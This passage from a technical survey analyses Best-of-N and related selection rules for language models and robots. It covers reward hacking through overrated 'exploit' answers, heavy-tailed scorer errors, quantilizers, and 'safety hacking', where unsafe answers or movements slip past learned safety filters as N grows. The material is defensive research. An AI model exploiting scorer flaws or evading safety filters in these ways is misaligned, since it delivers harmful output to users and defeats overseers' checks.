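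That result concerns percentiles, so it does not apply to raw scores, and it does not protect against exploits. In the three-answer example, the expected true reward of Best-of-Poisson peaks at 0.762 when μ is about 38, almost the same as Best-of-N, and also tends to zero as μ grows.

### What tuning gained

The paper's simplest test makes the score equal to its percentile, u, and the true reward proportional to u¹² · (1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. True reward rises with the score up to the 92nd percentile and falls above it. The formula for Best-of-N gives an expected true reward of 0.19 at N = 1, 0.68 at N = 12 or 13, and 0.32 at N = 80. HedgeTune found the peak at N = 12 or 13.

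A second test used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The team took a reward model's scores as the true reward and made a faulty scorer by reversing the order of the top summaries. With only the top 5% reversed, soft Best-of-N with the best β improved on Best-of-N by about 10% from roughly N = 50 on.

The most realistic test followed Coste and colleagues' set-up, with 12,600 answers per prompt and 44-million-parameter scorers trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Where true reward under Best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, soft Best-of-N with a tuned β kept it at its peak. With some scorers, any selection reduced true reward, so it was best to sample directly from the base model. Khalaf and colleagues present these results mainly as curves.

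Soft Best-of-N includes Best-of-N as a limiting case, so with a β tuned on true rewards it cannot do worse than Best-of-N on the same answers. Held-out prompts are a harder test. A single setting also has to work for every prompt, and no single N worked for both made-up prompts.

### Best-of-Tails: adjusting the rule to each prompt

Hsu and colleagues start from a bound on regret for rules that multiply the base model's probabilities by a weight w that rises with the score. One part of the bound depends only on the scorer and on how well the base model covers good answers. The part that depends on the rule is at most

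2 · exp( −N · E[w] / max w ) + ε_RM · √E[w²] / E[w] − (gain in expected score),

where the averages are over the base model's answers. The first term is the error from having only N samples. The second is the chi-squared margin from offline reinforcement learning, since √E[w²] / E[w] is the square root of the rule's own coverage coefficient. A rule that favours high scores more strongly increases both this margin and the gain.

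The bound can help compare rules but is often too loose to estimate their regret. In the three-answer example, the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the rule is about 1.47, which exceeds the largest possible regret of 0.8.

To find which rule's bound is lower, they model the gap between an answer's score and the maximum score of 1. The probability that the gap is at most g is g^(1/κ), where κ depends on the prompt. When κ is large, they call the score distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum. With κ = 10, about 79% of answers score above 0.9. With κ = 1 the share is 10%, and with κ = 0.1 it is one in ten billion.

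For large κ, the margin for exponential weights grows without limit as β shrinks, while the margin for the linear weights 1 + r̂/β stays bounded. This favours the linear rule, which Best-of-Tails identifies with the chi-squared penalty. For small κ, high scores are rare, the two margins are similar, and exponential weights gain more.

Best-of-Tails moves between the two using the Tsallis divergence,

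D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = ( E_π[ (π/π_ref)^(α−1) ] − 1 ) / (α − 1),

which approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and equals the chi-squared divergence at α = 2. The weight on an answer is

[ 1 + (α − 1) · r̂/β ]^( 1/(α−1) ).

For each prompt, the algorithm estimates κ from the K highest scores, with K about √N. The Hill estimate is the average of log( g_(K+1) / g_i ) over these K answers, where g_i is an answer's gap and g_(K+1) is the gap of the next answer down. If the top four scores are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the gaps are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With K = 3, the estimate is the average of log 8, log 4 and log 2, or 1.39. The algorithm then sets

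α = 1 + κ̂ / (κ̂ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is normally the median estimate across prompts, so a typical prompt gets α = 1.5.

The estimate is noisy but adequate for this purpose. Its standard error is about κ/√K, or 38% with 50 samples. For a typical prompt, an error of that size still leaves α between about 1.38 and 1.58.

### Experiments and weak points

Hsu and colleagues tested 40 combinations of task, base model and scorer, with ten trials each. They report that Best-of-Tails generally avoided the late decline of Best-of-N and reached a higher peak than the linear rule. It beat all the other rules on MATH with Mistral-7B and the Gemma scorer, matched Best-of-N on MMLU with Llama-3-3B and the Llama scorer, and finished close to the linear rule on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma scorer. The main comparisons are plotted as curves, so the direction of the differences is easier to read than their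 size.

The linear rule in these comparisons lacks the cut-off in Huang and colleagues' algorithm, as do the rules for every α above 1. Hsu and colleagues' derivation ends by shifting all the scores by a constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, but their algorithm rescales the weights instead. The two steps are equivalent only for exponential weights. A larger α mostly makes the algorithm return ordinary answers more often. In the three-answer example with many draws and the best β, its weights give an expected true reward of 0.703 at α = 1, about 0.737 at α = 1.1, 0.521 at α = 1.5 and 0.472 at α = 2.

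The estimate of κ also depends on the assumed maximum score. If a developer doubles that maximum and so halves every score, the estimate for the four scores above drops from 1.39 to 0.23, although the ranking is unchanged. Taking κ₀ from the same scorer partly offsets this change. The dependence matters because reward models trained on comparisons have no natural maximum.

The method is most cautious when selection has little room to improve the score. With κ = 10, the average score is already 0.91, so no selection rule can raise the expected score by more than 0.09.

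### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is usually called heavy-tailed when values far above the rest are fairly common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the term in this sense to the scorer's error instead of the score. It shows that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach a very high expected score at a small KL divergence without any gain in true reward.

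For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², so one answer in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy that returns such answers 0.1% of the time, and otherwise samples from the base model, raises the average score by at least about 1,000. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02, so a KL penalty has little effect on it, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million. Errors this large cannot occur when scores are confined to between 0 and 1, as in Best-of-Tails.

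Gui and colleagues work out how different error distributions affect Best-of-N. They assume the score equals a bounded true reward plus an independent error. The table applies their formula to a case where half the answers are correct (true reward 1) and half are wrong (true reward 0).

| Error distribution | Chance that an answer scoring 5 is correct | Chance that an answer scoring 100 is correct | Best-of-N as N grows |
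|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 98.9% | Nearly 100% | Keeps improving |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | Levels off |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 68.5% | 51.0% | Rises, then returns to 50% |

A wrong answer needs an error of 5 to score 5, while a correct one needs an error of only 4. If errors are normally distributed, this difference of 1 matters more as scores rise, so a higher score is stronger evidence that the answer is correct. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a high score barely distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

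Normally distributed scoring errors are safe for Best-of-N only if their spread does not depend on answer quality. If the errors vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones, the highest scores belong mostly to wrong answers, and Best-of-N can do worse than a random pick. In one simulated case where Best-of-N's performance declined, the scorer still ranked pairs correctly 82.8% of the time.

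The paper concludes that whether Best-of-N declines depends on the tail of the error, and that the N at which the decline starts depends on the correlation between score and true reward. Simulations with N up to 512 mostly support this. In the main set, errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six correlations tested, from 0.5 to 0.95, and the decline was later and smaller at higher correlations. Normal errors never produced a decline. The claim about correlation is only approximate, however. In one of the paper's own calculations, with 3 degrees of freedom, the best N stays at 11 when the error triples in size, even though this lowers the correlation considerably.

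### An audit of the top scores

Gui and colleagues turn this analysis into a test called tail excess. It is the average true reward of a prompt's top-scoring answers minus the average for all its answers, averaged over prompts. A negative value means that a random pick from the top-scoring answers is worse, on average, than a random pick from the whole sample. The test uses scores only to rank answers, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the result.

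How many top answers the audit includes determines which values of N it covers, because Best-of-N depends mostly on about the top 1/N of answers. In the three-answer example, the tail excess is +0.28 for the top 1% of answers and −0.44 for the top 0.1%, so an audit of the top 1% would miss the collapse at N = 1,000.

They applied the audit to a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt, covering 13 learned reward models on each of five tasks. Six of the 65 model-task combinations had negative tail excess in the top four answers, and all six were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell 5.9 points by N = 32. With three others, drawing a second answer already lowered accuracy, and the losses by N = 32 ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points.

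To test whether the audit can guide the choice of N, the team split the prompts in half. If tail excess was negative in one half, they chose the best cap on N from that half and measured its effect on the other. The caps added an average of 0.85 points of accuracy over always using N = 32 across all 65 combinations, and 9.2 points on the six with negative tail excess. Soft Best-of-N on percentiles, with β tuned on the same half, added 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on those six, so a hard cap had no clear advantage over softer selection.

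Tail excess was also hardly better than pairwise ranking accuracy at predicting where a cap would help. When a case where the cap clearly helped was compared with one where it did not, the first had worse tail excess 98.3% of the time and worse ranking accuracy 97.2% of the time. The cap clearly helped in only nine of the 130 cases, so the data cannot show which measure predicts better. Unlike ranking accuracy, tail excess also indicates which values of N are risky.

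A third predictor, the spread of the top scores, used no true rewards and got the order right only 35.5% of the time, with an interval that includes the 50% expected from guessing. This is indirect evidence about Best-of-Tails, which uses the Hill estimate instead of the spread. Gui and colleagues did not compare their caps with Best-of-Tails or the chi-squared rule, citing unnormalised scores and missing answer likelihoods. The chi-squared sampler does not need likelihoods, so they could have made at least that comparison by normalising the scores.

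### What scores alone cannot reveal

A selector can measure the shape of the score distribution but not the error in the highest scores. In the three-answer example, the scores would be the same if the exploit were excellent instead of worthless, so no rule that uses only scores could treat the two cases differently.

If the two cases are equally likely, Best-of-N with 1,000 draws has an average true reward of 0.61. Best-of-Tails with a very small β gives about 0.59 in both cases. If the sample contains an answer with the maximum score, the Hill estimate is infinite and α is 2. Otherwise the top scores are all equal, the estimate is zero, and the rule returns the good answer. Real scores seldom tie or reach the maximum, so the switch would be less abrupt in practice. This form of caution slightly lowers the average in this example, and is worthwhile only if there is some reason to think that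 top scores on such prompts are usually wrong.

True rewards can supply that reason, and it may not take many labels. To check Best-of-N at N = 1,000, a developer can run it on 400 prompts and label only the 400 answers it returns. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is then at most 2.5 percentage points. Labelling randomly chosen answers would take far more work, because Best-of-N would never return most of them at that N.

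Such a check cannot rule out a decline at larger N. Gui and colleagues prove that an error affecting a share η of answers changes the result of Best-of-N by at most N · η times the range of the true reward. If one answer in 100,000 receives a wildly wrong score, the effect at N = 100 is at most 0.1% of that range. That is too small to notice, even if Best-of-N usually selects such answers at N = 1,000,000.

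The labels must also come from the same task. In the public dataset, none of the 13 reward models had negative tail excess on the four non-programming tasks, so an audit on those tasks would have missed all six failures.

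## Win rate as the goal: when Best-of-N is already optimal

HedgeTune and the tail-excess audit need answers with known true rewards. These are easy to get for a mathematics problem, but for an essay or a piece of advice, people can only say which of two answers they prefer. In their paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Sriraman and Block therefore judge a selection rule by how often its answer beats a rival answer. By this standard, a tuned Best-of-N is close to optimal.

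### Counting wins

The win rate of a policy π is the chance that its answer y beats an ordinary draw y′ from the base model, with ties counting half:

R(π) = P( r*(y) > r*(y′) ) + ½ · P( r*(y) = r*(y′) ).

The base model's win rate is 50%. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the good answer has a win rate of 95%, because it beats the ordinary answers and the exploit and ties with other good answers. Always giving an ordinary answer wins about 45% of the time, and always giving the exploit wins 0.05%. Regret now means the comparator's win rate minus the selection rule's.

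Sriraman and Block also replace mean squared error with *pairwise error*, ε_pw, which measures how often the score and the true reward disagree about which of two responses is better. For two independent draws from the base model, the error is 1 if the score and the true reward rank them in opposite orders, ½ if exactly one of the two measures gives a tie, and 0 if they agree. ε_pw is the average error over these pairs. In the example, the score and the true reward disagree only when exactly one of the two draws is the exploit, so ε_pw is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002.

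One reason for the change is that reward models learn from comparisons, which determine the order of answers more directly than the size of their rewards. Another is that squared error depends on the units of the score. Multiplying all three scores in the example by ten raises the mean squared error from 0.001 to about 17, but Best-of-N still picks the same answers and ε_pw is still 0.002. Rescaling doesn't affect rules that use only the order of the scores, but it changes the chi-squared rule and soft Best-of-N unless β is rescaled too, so Sriraman and Block's statement that it leaves every selection rule unchanged is too broad.

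A score can have a small pairwise error without having a small mean squared error, and vice versa. If it orders every answer correctly, its pairwise error is zero, however far its values are from the true rewards. Conversely, suppose many answers have true rewards within 0.005 of each other, and the score's value for each answer is off by 0.01, up or down at random. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, but the score misorders a quarter of the pairs among those answers.

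### The bounds for a tuned N

The new theory measures coverage by how much of the comparator's probability lies above a cap on the ratio π*/π_ref. For a cap M, this excess is

E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) = E_{y ∼ π_ref} [ max( 0, π*(y)/π_ref(y) − M ) ].

"Always good" has a ratio of 10, so half of its probability is above a cap of 5 and none is above a cap of 10. The excess is never larger than the share of the comparator's answers with a ratio of at least M. Chen and colleagues used that share as their coverage measure.

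Sriraman and Block prove that the win-rate regret of Best-of-N is at most a constant times

N · ε_pw + E_M(π* ‖ π_ref), with M = N / log(1/ε_pw).

(The theorem as printed has an extra factor of log(1/ε_pw) in the first term, which the proof does not need.)

The proof first trims the comparator so that its ratio never exceeds M. This moves a share E_M of its probability to other answers, which changes its win rate by at most E_M. The rest follows the expected-reward proof. Best-of-N scores at least as well as rejection sampling from the same draws, which has a probability of about e^(−N/M) of failing to imitate the trimmed comparator. Because Best-of-N's own ratio is at most N, its win rate according to the scores can exceed its true win rate by at most N · ε_pw.

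Since E_M is at most C/M, where C is the coverage coefficient, the best N gives a regret of order √(C · ε_pw), up to a logarithmic factor. The floor for expected reward has the same form, with ε_RM² in place of ε_pw, but Best-of-N cannot always reach it. The difference comes from how the two error measures weight small errors. An error of 0.1 on one answer in ten adds 0.001 to the mean squared error, the same as an error of 1.0 on one answer in 1,000, but Best-of-N is likely to sample an answer with the more common error at a much smaller N. Pairwise error does not give small errors less weight, because a misordered pair counts in full however close the two scores are.

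A matching lower bound shows that no other method has a better guarantee. The proof gives every answer the same score. Whatever the method does, at least half of the base model's probability lies on answers that the method returns at most twice as often as the base model. From these, the proof picks a set A with total probability ε and makes its answers correct and all others wrong. The comparator gives the answers in A M times as often as the base model does. Its win rate then exceeds the method's by at least

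½ · (M − 2) · ε.

With ε = 0.002 and M = 100, that is 9.8 percentage points. As with the floor for expected reward, the true reward is chosen to make a given method do badly, so it depends on the method.

Sriraman and Block also show that the number of samples is hard to reduce. If only a fraction 1/M of the base model's answers are good, any method needs about M draws to find one, even with a perfect scorer.

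They suggest that these results partly explain the practical success of Best-of-N, but the upper bound is informative only for a scorer far more accurate than most. If a scorer misorders 10% of pairs, the error term reaches 1 at N = 10, and the bound is uninformative for any N of 10 or more. The largest summary scorers that Eisenstein and colleagues trained agreed with human preferences only 71.4% of the time, yet Best-of-N with 64 samples still helped. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human labels, but all of it would have to be noise for the bound to be very informative at N = 64. A small ε_pw also doesn't guarantee a useful scorer. The lower bound's scorer carries no information, yet its pairwise error is below 0.2% because nearly all the true rewards are tied.

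### Capping the ratio

Best-of-N can still overoptimise when judged by win rate. In the three-answer example, its win rate peaks at 90.6% with 38 draws, the same N that maximises expected reward, then falls to 86.0% with 100 draws and 35.0% with 1,000. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) points out that Best-of-N has no fixed target distribution, so each increase in N moves it further from the base model.

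Sriraman and Block give it a fixed target by choosing the policy that maximises

E_π[ r̂ ] − R_max · E_M(π ‖ π_ref),

where R_max is the highest possible score. Moving probability from one answer to another can raise the expected score by at most R_max per unit moved. Since the penalty charges R_max for every unit above the cap, going above it never pays. The penalty is therefore equivalent to a hard limit of M on the ratio π/π_ref. A smaller multiplier than R_max would not guarantee this.

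If a policy can raise an answer's probability to at most M times its base probability, the best policy does this for the highest-scoring answers, which means sampling from the top 1/M of the base model's answers, ranked by score. To approximate this, the algorithm draws N answers and returns one at random from the N/M with the highest scores, rounding N/M up to a whole number. It needs no fitted cut-off or rejection sampling. When N is at most M, only the top answer qualifies, so the rule is the same as Best-of-N.

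Its win-rate regret is at most a constant times

E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) + M · ε_pw + 1/N.

The error term now depends on M instead of N, so drawing more samples can only strengthen the guarantee, but the actual win rate can still fall. In the three-answer example with M = 20, the rule returns the best of 20 draws and wins 87.2% of the time. With 21 draws, it picks at random from the top two, and the win rate drops to 82.4%. As N grows, the win rate recovers and approaches 93.1%.

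This bound applies when the rival answer comes from the base model. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval often use a stronger model as the rival. Sriraman and Block handle that case by assuming that the rival is at most L times as likely as the base model to give any particular answer. The first two terms then grow by a factor of L, and the last becomes √(M/N). If M = 20 and we ignore constants, reducing the last term to 0.05 takes 8,000 samples instead of 20. L may also be very large when a small base model competes with a much stronger one. Sriraman and Block doubt that good comparators usually meet such a limit. They say they make the assumption for convenience and leave weaker assumptions to later work.

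### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed the same rule a decade earlier, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as a safer design for AI agents in general. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions in some trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Sriraman and Block do not cite her work, but their target policy is exactly a quantilizer with the base model as the trusted distribution, the reward model's score as the utility, and q = 1/M.

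Taylor justified the rule as a way to limit harm. A quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times as high, however harmful each action is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the examples of a factor of 10 for the top 10% of actions and 100 for the top 1%. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that meet this limit. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that choosing the top actions yields the most utility when no action's probability ratio can exceed a given value.

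Neither Best-of-N with N = 20 nor a quantilizer with q = 0.05 returns any answer more than 20 times as often as the base model does. In the three-answer example, both return the exploit about 2% of the time. But Best-of-N's 20 draws contain neither a good answer nor the exploit about 12% of the time, so its expected true reward is 0.737, compared with 0.784 for the quantilizer, which needs more samples. The table compares the exact policies, with the chi-squared rule at its best β.

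| Rule | Chance of returning the exploit | Win rate | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 0.1% | 50.0% | 0.440 |
| Best-of-N, N = 38 | 3.7% | 90.6% | 0.763 |
| Best-of-N, N = 1,000 | 63.2% | 35.0% | 0.294 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 2.0% | 93.1% | 0.784 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.04 | 1.5% | 93.6% | 0.788 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.101 | 1.0% | 94.1% | 0.792 |

The best q is just large enough to include every good answer and the exploit, and finding it requires the same knowledge as tuning N or β. The expected true reward is at least 0.7 for a cap M between about 8 and 125, a sixteenfold range, compared with ninefold for N and more than thirtyfold for β. On the harder prompt, where good answers make up only 1% of draws, q = 0.05 includes so many ordinary answers that the expected true reward drops to 0.472. With q = 0.011, it is 0.727 on both prompts, the same as the chi-squared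 rule's average over the two with a single β.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. For an agent acting in the world, a trusted distribution over actions is hard to specify. A language model provides a distribution to sample from, so the rule takes only a few lines of code. The harm limit still depends on that distribution, so if the base model often gives harmful answers, the quantilizer can give many more of them.

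MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A similar problem would arise if a developer applied the rule to each sentence of an answer instead of to the whole answer. With q = 0.1 and ten sentences, each step can multiply a continuation's probability by ten, so the complete answer can become ten billion times as likely as it was under the base model.

### Where the chi-squared rule loses

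Sriraman and Block prove that for any factor c, there is a problem on which the chi-squared rule's win-rate regret is at least c times the capped rule's, even when both rules use their best settings.

Their construction has the same three kinds of answer as the running example, but the good answer scores barely above the ordinary ones. Suppose the ordinary answers score 0, the good one 0.1 and the exploit 1.0, with the probabilities and the order of the true rewards unchanged. The scores rank the answers as before, so ε_pw is still 0.002 and the quantilizer with q = 0.101 still wins 94.1% of the time. The chi-squared rule boosts answers in proportion to how far they score above the cut-off, so it boosts the exploit at least ten times as much as the good answer. At its best β, it returns the exploit 9.1% of the time and wins only 86.4% of the time.

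Much of this loss comes from the spacing of the scores, which a developer can change. Replacing each score with its percentile among the base model's answers, with ties placed in the middle of their range, gives about 0.45, 0.95 and 1.00. The chi-squared rule then wins 94.0% of the time at its best β. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to give the rule raw scores from a model trained on comparisons, since the spacing of those scores may mean little, but it is a weaker reason to abandon the rule.

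The paper has no experiments, so how often real scores are spaced this badly is unknown. Sriraman and Block expect Best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever a developer does not need protection at large N, since the capped rule performs similarly and M needs tuning too. They also acknowledge that their rule may be too conservative in practice because it ignores information about an answer in the reward model's internal representations.

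### What a win rate leaves out

Sriraman and Block's theory does not contradict that of Huang and colleagues, because the two use different measures of the scorer's error and different goals. For right-or-wrong answers, the goals are the same up to a constant factor, and a tuned Best-of-N is nearly optimal under both theories. For graded rewards, if only the squared error is known to be small, the usual argument bounds the capped rule's expected-reward regret by about C/M + √(M · ε_RM²). This is the Best-of-N bound with M in place of N, so it does not show that the capped rule improves on Best-of-N.

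For graded rewards, a small pairwise error does not guarantee a high expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove this for rewards without an upper limit, where the loss can be arbitrarily large even as ε_pw tends to zero. The loss can also be large when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that 99.8% of answers are worth 0.1, 0.1% are worth 0.11, and 0.1% are worth 1.0, and that the scorer ranks the 0.11 answers highest and the 1.0 answers next. It misorders only two pairs in a million. With enough samples, Best-of-N returns an answer worth 0.11, which wins 99.85% of the time. An answer worth 1.0 would win 99.95% of the time, so the loss is only 0.1 percentage points in win rate but 0.89 in true reward.

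Win rate also doesn't measure how bad a losing answer is. If the exploit in the three-answer example were dangerous advice with a true reward of −100 instead of 0, every comparison would come out the same way, so 38 draws would still give the best win rate for Best-of-N. But the expected true reward would be about −3.0 at N = 38 and about −1.2 at q = 0.05. A single draw from the base model would earn 0.34, more than Best-of-N at any larger N. Win rate is a reasonable goal for a writing assistant whose worst answers only waste a reader's time, but a poor one for medical or security advice, where the harm from a rare answer can outweigh the good from all the others.

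Sriraman and Block question whether a numerical true reward exists at all when people only ever compare answers. Comparisons contain some information about the size of a quality gap, because people split more evenly over answers of similar quality. A win rate that gives the whole win to the slightly better answer discards that information. But comparisons contain very little information about extreme gaps. Under the standard model of preferences, in which the log-odds of a choice equal the reward gap, a gap of 10 means the worse answer wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and a gap of 20 about once in 485 million. No realistic number of comparisons could distinguish a bad answer from a catastrophic one, so a developer who needs to avoid catastrophic answers has to collect separate labels for harm.

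## Learned safety filters and robot control: what conservative selection cannot repair

A developer can use separate labels for harm to train a safety model that estimates whether an answer is safe. One common use of this model is constrained Best-of-N, which draws N answers, discards those with a safety score below a threshold b, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward model score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when the filter makes mistakes. The paper defines safety hacking as returning an unsafe answer that passes the filter.

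### When the filter's mistakes score well

Suppose that 10% of the base model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, and the filter blocks 99% of them. On average, one draw in 1,000 is then an unsafe answer that passes the filter. If these answers outscore every safe one, they act like the exploit in the three-answer example. Constrained Best-of-N then returns an unsafe answer 63% of the time at N = 1,000 and 95% of the time at N = 3,000.

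The filter's mean squared error is still only about 0.0009 if it gives these answers a safety score of 0.95 and is exactly right about all the others. The reward model's error can be even smaller, because the unsafe answers need only a slightly higher score than the safe ones. Wachi and colleagues prove that such problems exist however small both average errors are.

Unsafe answers can also win without outscoring every safe one. For any score t, let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let Ψ_B(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. The chance of safety hacking is at least

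(1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N,

which is the probability that the sample contains an unsafe passing answer above t and no safe one. If some threshold t rises with N so that N · Ψ_A(t) tends to zero while N · Ψ_B(t) grows without limit, the chance of safety hacking tends to 1. The unsafe answers then have the heavier tail, meaning that they vastly outnumber safe answers at the highest scores, even if they are rare overall.

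In the paper's simulation, 39% of draws are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter blocks the rest. Safe answers have a true reward of 0.8, to which the reward model adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Unsafe answers that pass have a true reward of 0.2 and an error with a standard deviation of 1.0. For a safe answer to score above 2.0, its error must exceed six standard deviations, compared with 1.8 for an unsafe one. About one draw in 2,800 is therefore an unsafe answer that passes the filter and scores above 2.0, compared with one in 2.6 billion for safe answers.

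Constrained Best-of-N returned an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time at N = 1 and 99.96% at N = 8,192. When both groups had an error spread of 0.2, the rate fell to zero by N = 32, so a large N is harmful only with the heavier tail.

### A bound that holds at every N

Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among the base model's answers that pass the filter. A random pick from these answers is unsafe with probability κ. For a policy π that returns only passing answers, let C be its coverage coefficient relative to such a random pick, so that C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence between the two. Wachi and colleagues prove that

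| P_π(unsafe) − κ | ≤ √( (C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ) ).

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as the earlier bound on reward error did. The paper also bounds κ. An unsafe answer that passes has a safety score of at least b when it should have zero, so κ is at most the filter's mean squared error divided by the product of b² and the share of answers that pass.

Their constrained pessimistic sampler limits C by applying the chi-squared rule to the answers that pass, after clipping their scores to a range of width R. This keeps C at or below 1 + R/β, so whenever at least one answer passes, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

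κ + √( (R/β) · κ · (1 − κ) )

at every N. With R/β = 4, this is 6.4% if κ is 0.1%, but 66% if κ is 9%. As with exploits, the guarantee is useful against rare errors and weak against common ones. Nor can any choice of β clean the set of passing answers. Even a policy that never departs from a random pick, with C = 1, returns an unsafe answer with probability κ.

In the simulation, κ was 2.5% and R was 4. With β = 1, the sampler returned unsafe answers between 1.5% and 2.4% of the time at every N tested, far below the bound of 34%. With β = 0.02, the rate reached 15.2% at N = 8,192. The simulation cannot measure how much reward is lost by being cautious, because all safe answers have the same true reward. The sampler with β = 1 earned about 0.79, close to the 0.785 that a random pick from the passing answers would earn.

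### Two reward models, opposite results

Wachi and colleagues then used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from three benchmarks of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and a classifier from HarmBench judged whether they were unsafe. The recorded failures are therefore disagreements between two learned classifiers, and some may be mistakes by the HarmBench classifier.

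With the Beaver reward model, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. At N = 256, no safe answer passed the filter in 1.6% of cases. In another 11.7%, a safe answer was available but an unsafe one scored higher. Most of the failures therefore came from the reward model's ranking rather than a lack of safe answers.

Beaver's training may explain this. As Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, which trains one model on helpfulness labels and another on harm labels. A model that learned only helpfulness could easily score an answer that carries out a harmful request above one that refuses.

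Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, reversed the trend. The answers, filter decisions and safety judgments stayed the same, but the rate at N = 256 was only 6.8%. Skywork gave its highest scores mostly to safe answers, so hard selection chose unsafe ones less often. The pessimistic sampler weakened this useful preference too, and its rate was 8.7%. Regularised selection is therefore not always safer than constrained Best-of-N. The bound limits departures from κ in both directions, and its value does not show which direction the reward model favours.

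A second filter, ShieldGemma, gave weaker evidence of amplification. With Beaver as the scorer, the rate rose from 12.1% (standard error 1.0 points) to 14.8% (standard error 1.3 points).

Chittepu and colleagues use a penalty instead of a hard filter. Best-of-N scores each answer by r̂ − λ · c, where c is a learned estimate of harm. They choose λ by binary search on a small set of prompts, so that the average estimated harm meets a chosen budget. The calculation is exact for a KL-penalised policy, which Best-of-N only approximates. Because the budget applies to an average, very harmless answers can offset a few harmful ones. If the harm model misses an unsafe answer, the score subtracts little or nothing for it, so that answer can still be selected, as it could with a hard filter.

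### Choosing a robot's next movement

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested a weighted sum of this kind in robot control. They used Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. At each decision, π0.5 proposed N short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted the next five control steps of each. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence for five steps before the process repeated. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so each involved up to 40 selections.

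The score was

0.5 × safety + 0.5 × task progress.

The safety score is 0 if the simulator predicts no violation and falls to −1 as predicted violations increase. The task score runs from −1 to 1 and rewards steps such as approaching an object, grasping it and moving it towards its goal.

The tasks come from *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark built to check safety constraints at every time step. Khattar and colleagues used its four suites on physical safety, which cover safe grasping, interaction with people, obstacles on a table and hands holding objects. Each suite has five tasks at three levels of difficulty, giving 60 cases in total, and the team ran each case ten times. They introduced three errors into the simulator that scored the movements: noise of about 10 cm in each coordinate of the predicted object positions, an arm that responded too weakly,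 and one that responded too strongly.

Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and violated a constraint in 10.3%. With an accurate simulator and N = 75, these figures improved to 49.8% and 4.5%. With the faulty simulators, they averaged 47.0% and 9.1%, so selection still helped slightly overall but lost most of its safety benefit.

Some groups of tasks got worse as N grew. In the hardest tasks with people, where the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. With 18 repetitions per case instead of ten, safe completion fell similarly, from 77% to 64%. The predicted reward also fell in this group, which does not fit the usual pattern of a rising score and falling quality. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, so they show that a decline can happen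 but not how common it is.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, saw a similar decline with a learned scorer. They trained one on 500 synthetic comparisons and used it to choose among noisy copies of a robot's planned action. At N = 16 and above, the chosen action did worse than a single noisy copy. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single copy at every N.

### Unsafe movements that look safe

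Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing an unsafe movement. In the first, the simulator predicts the violation but the task score outweighs it, which giving safety more weight can prevent. In the second, the simulator predicts no violation, so extra weight on safety does not help.

To isolate the missed violations, the team applied a safety-first rule to saved decisions from the runs with position noise. This form of constrained Best-of-N discards every movement with a predicted violation, then picks the remaining movement with the highest task score. It picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75.

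Part of this rise may come from the counting method, which leaves out decisions where all five movements had a predicted violation. There were 268 such decisions at N = 5 and none at N = 75, so the count at N = 75 includes decisions from situations that were probably more dangerous. Under weighted selection, missed violations also rose in the runs with the other two errors, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

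They conclude that no rule based on the simulator's predictions can filter out these movements, but this holds only for rules that use the predicted violations alone. A stricter rule could also use the predicted distances and require a wider margin around people and obstacles, though it would reject some safe movements too.

### Softer selection and new weights

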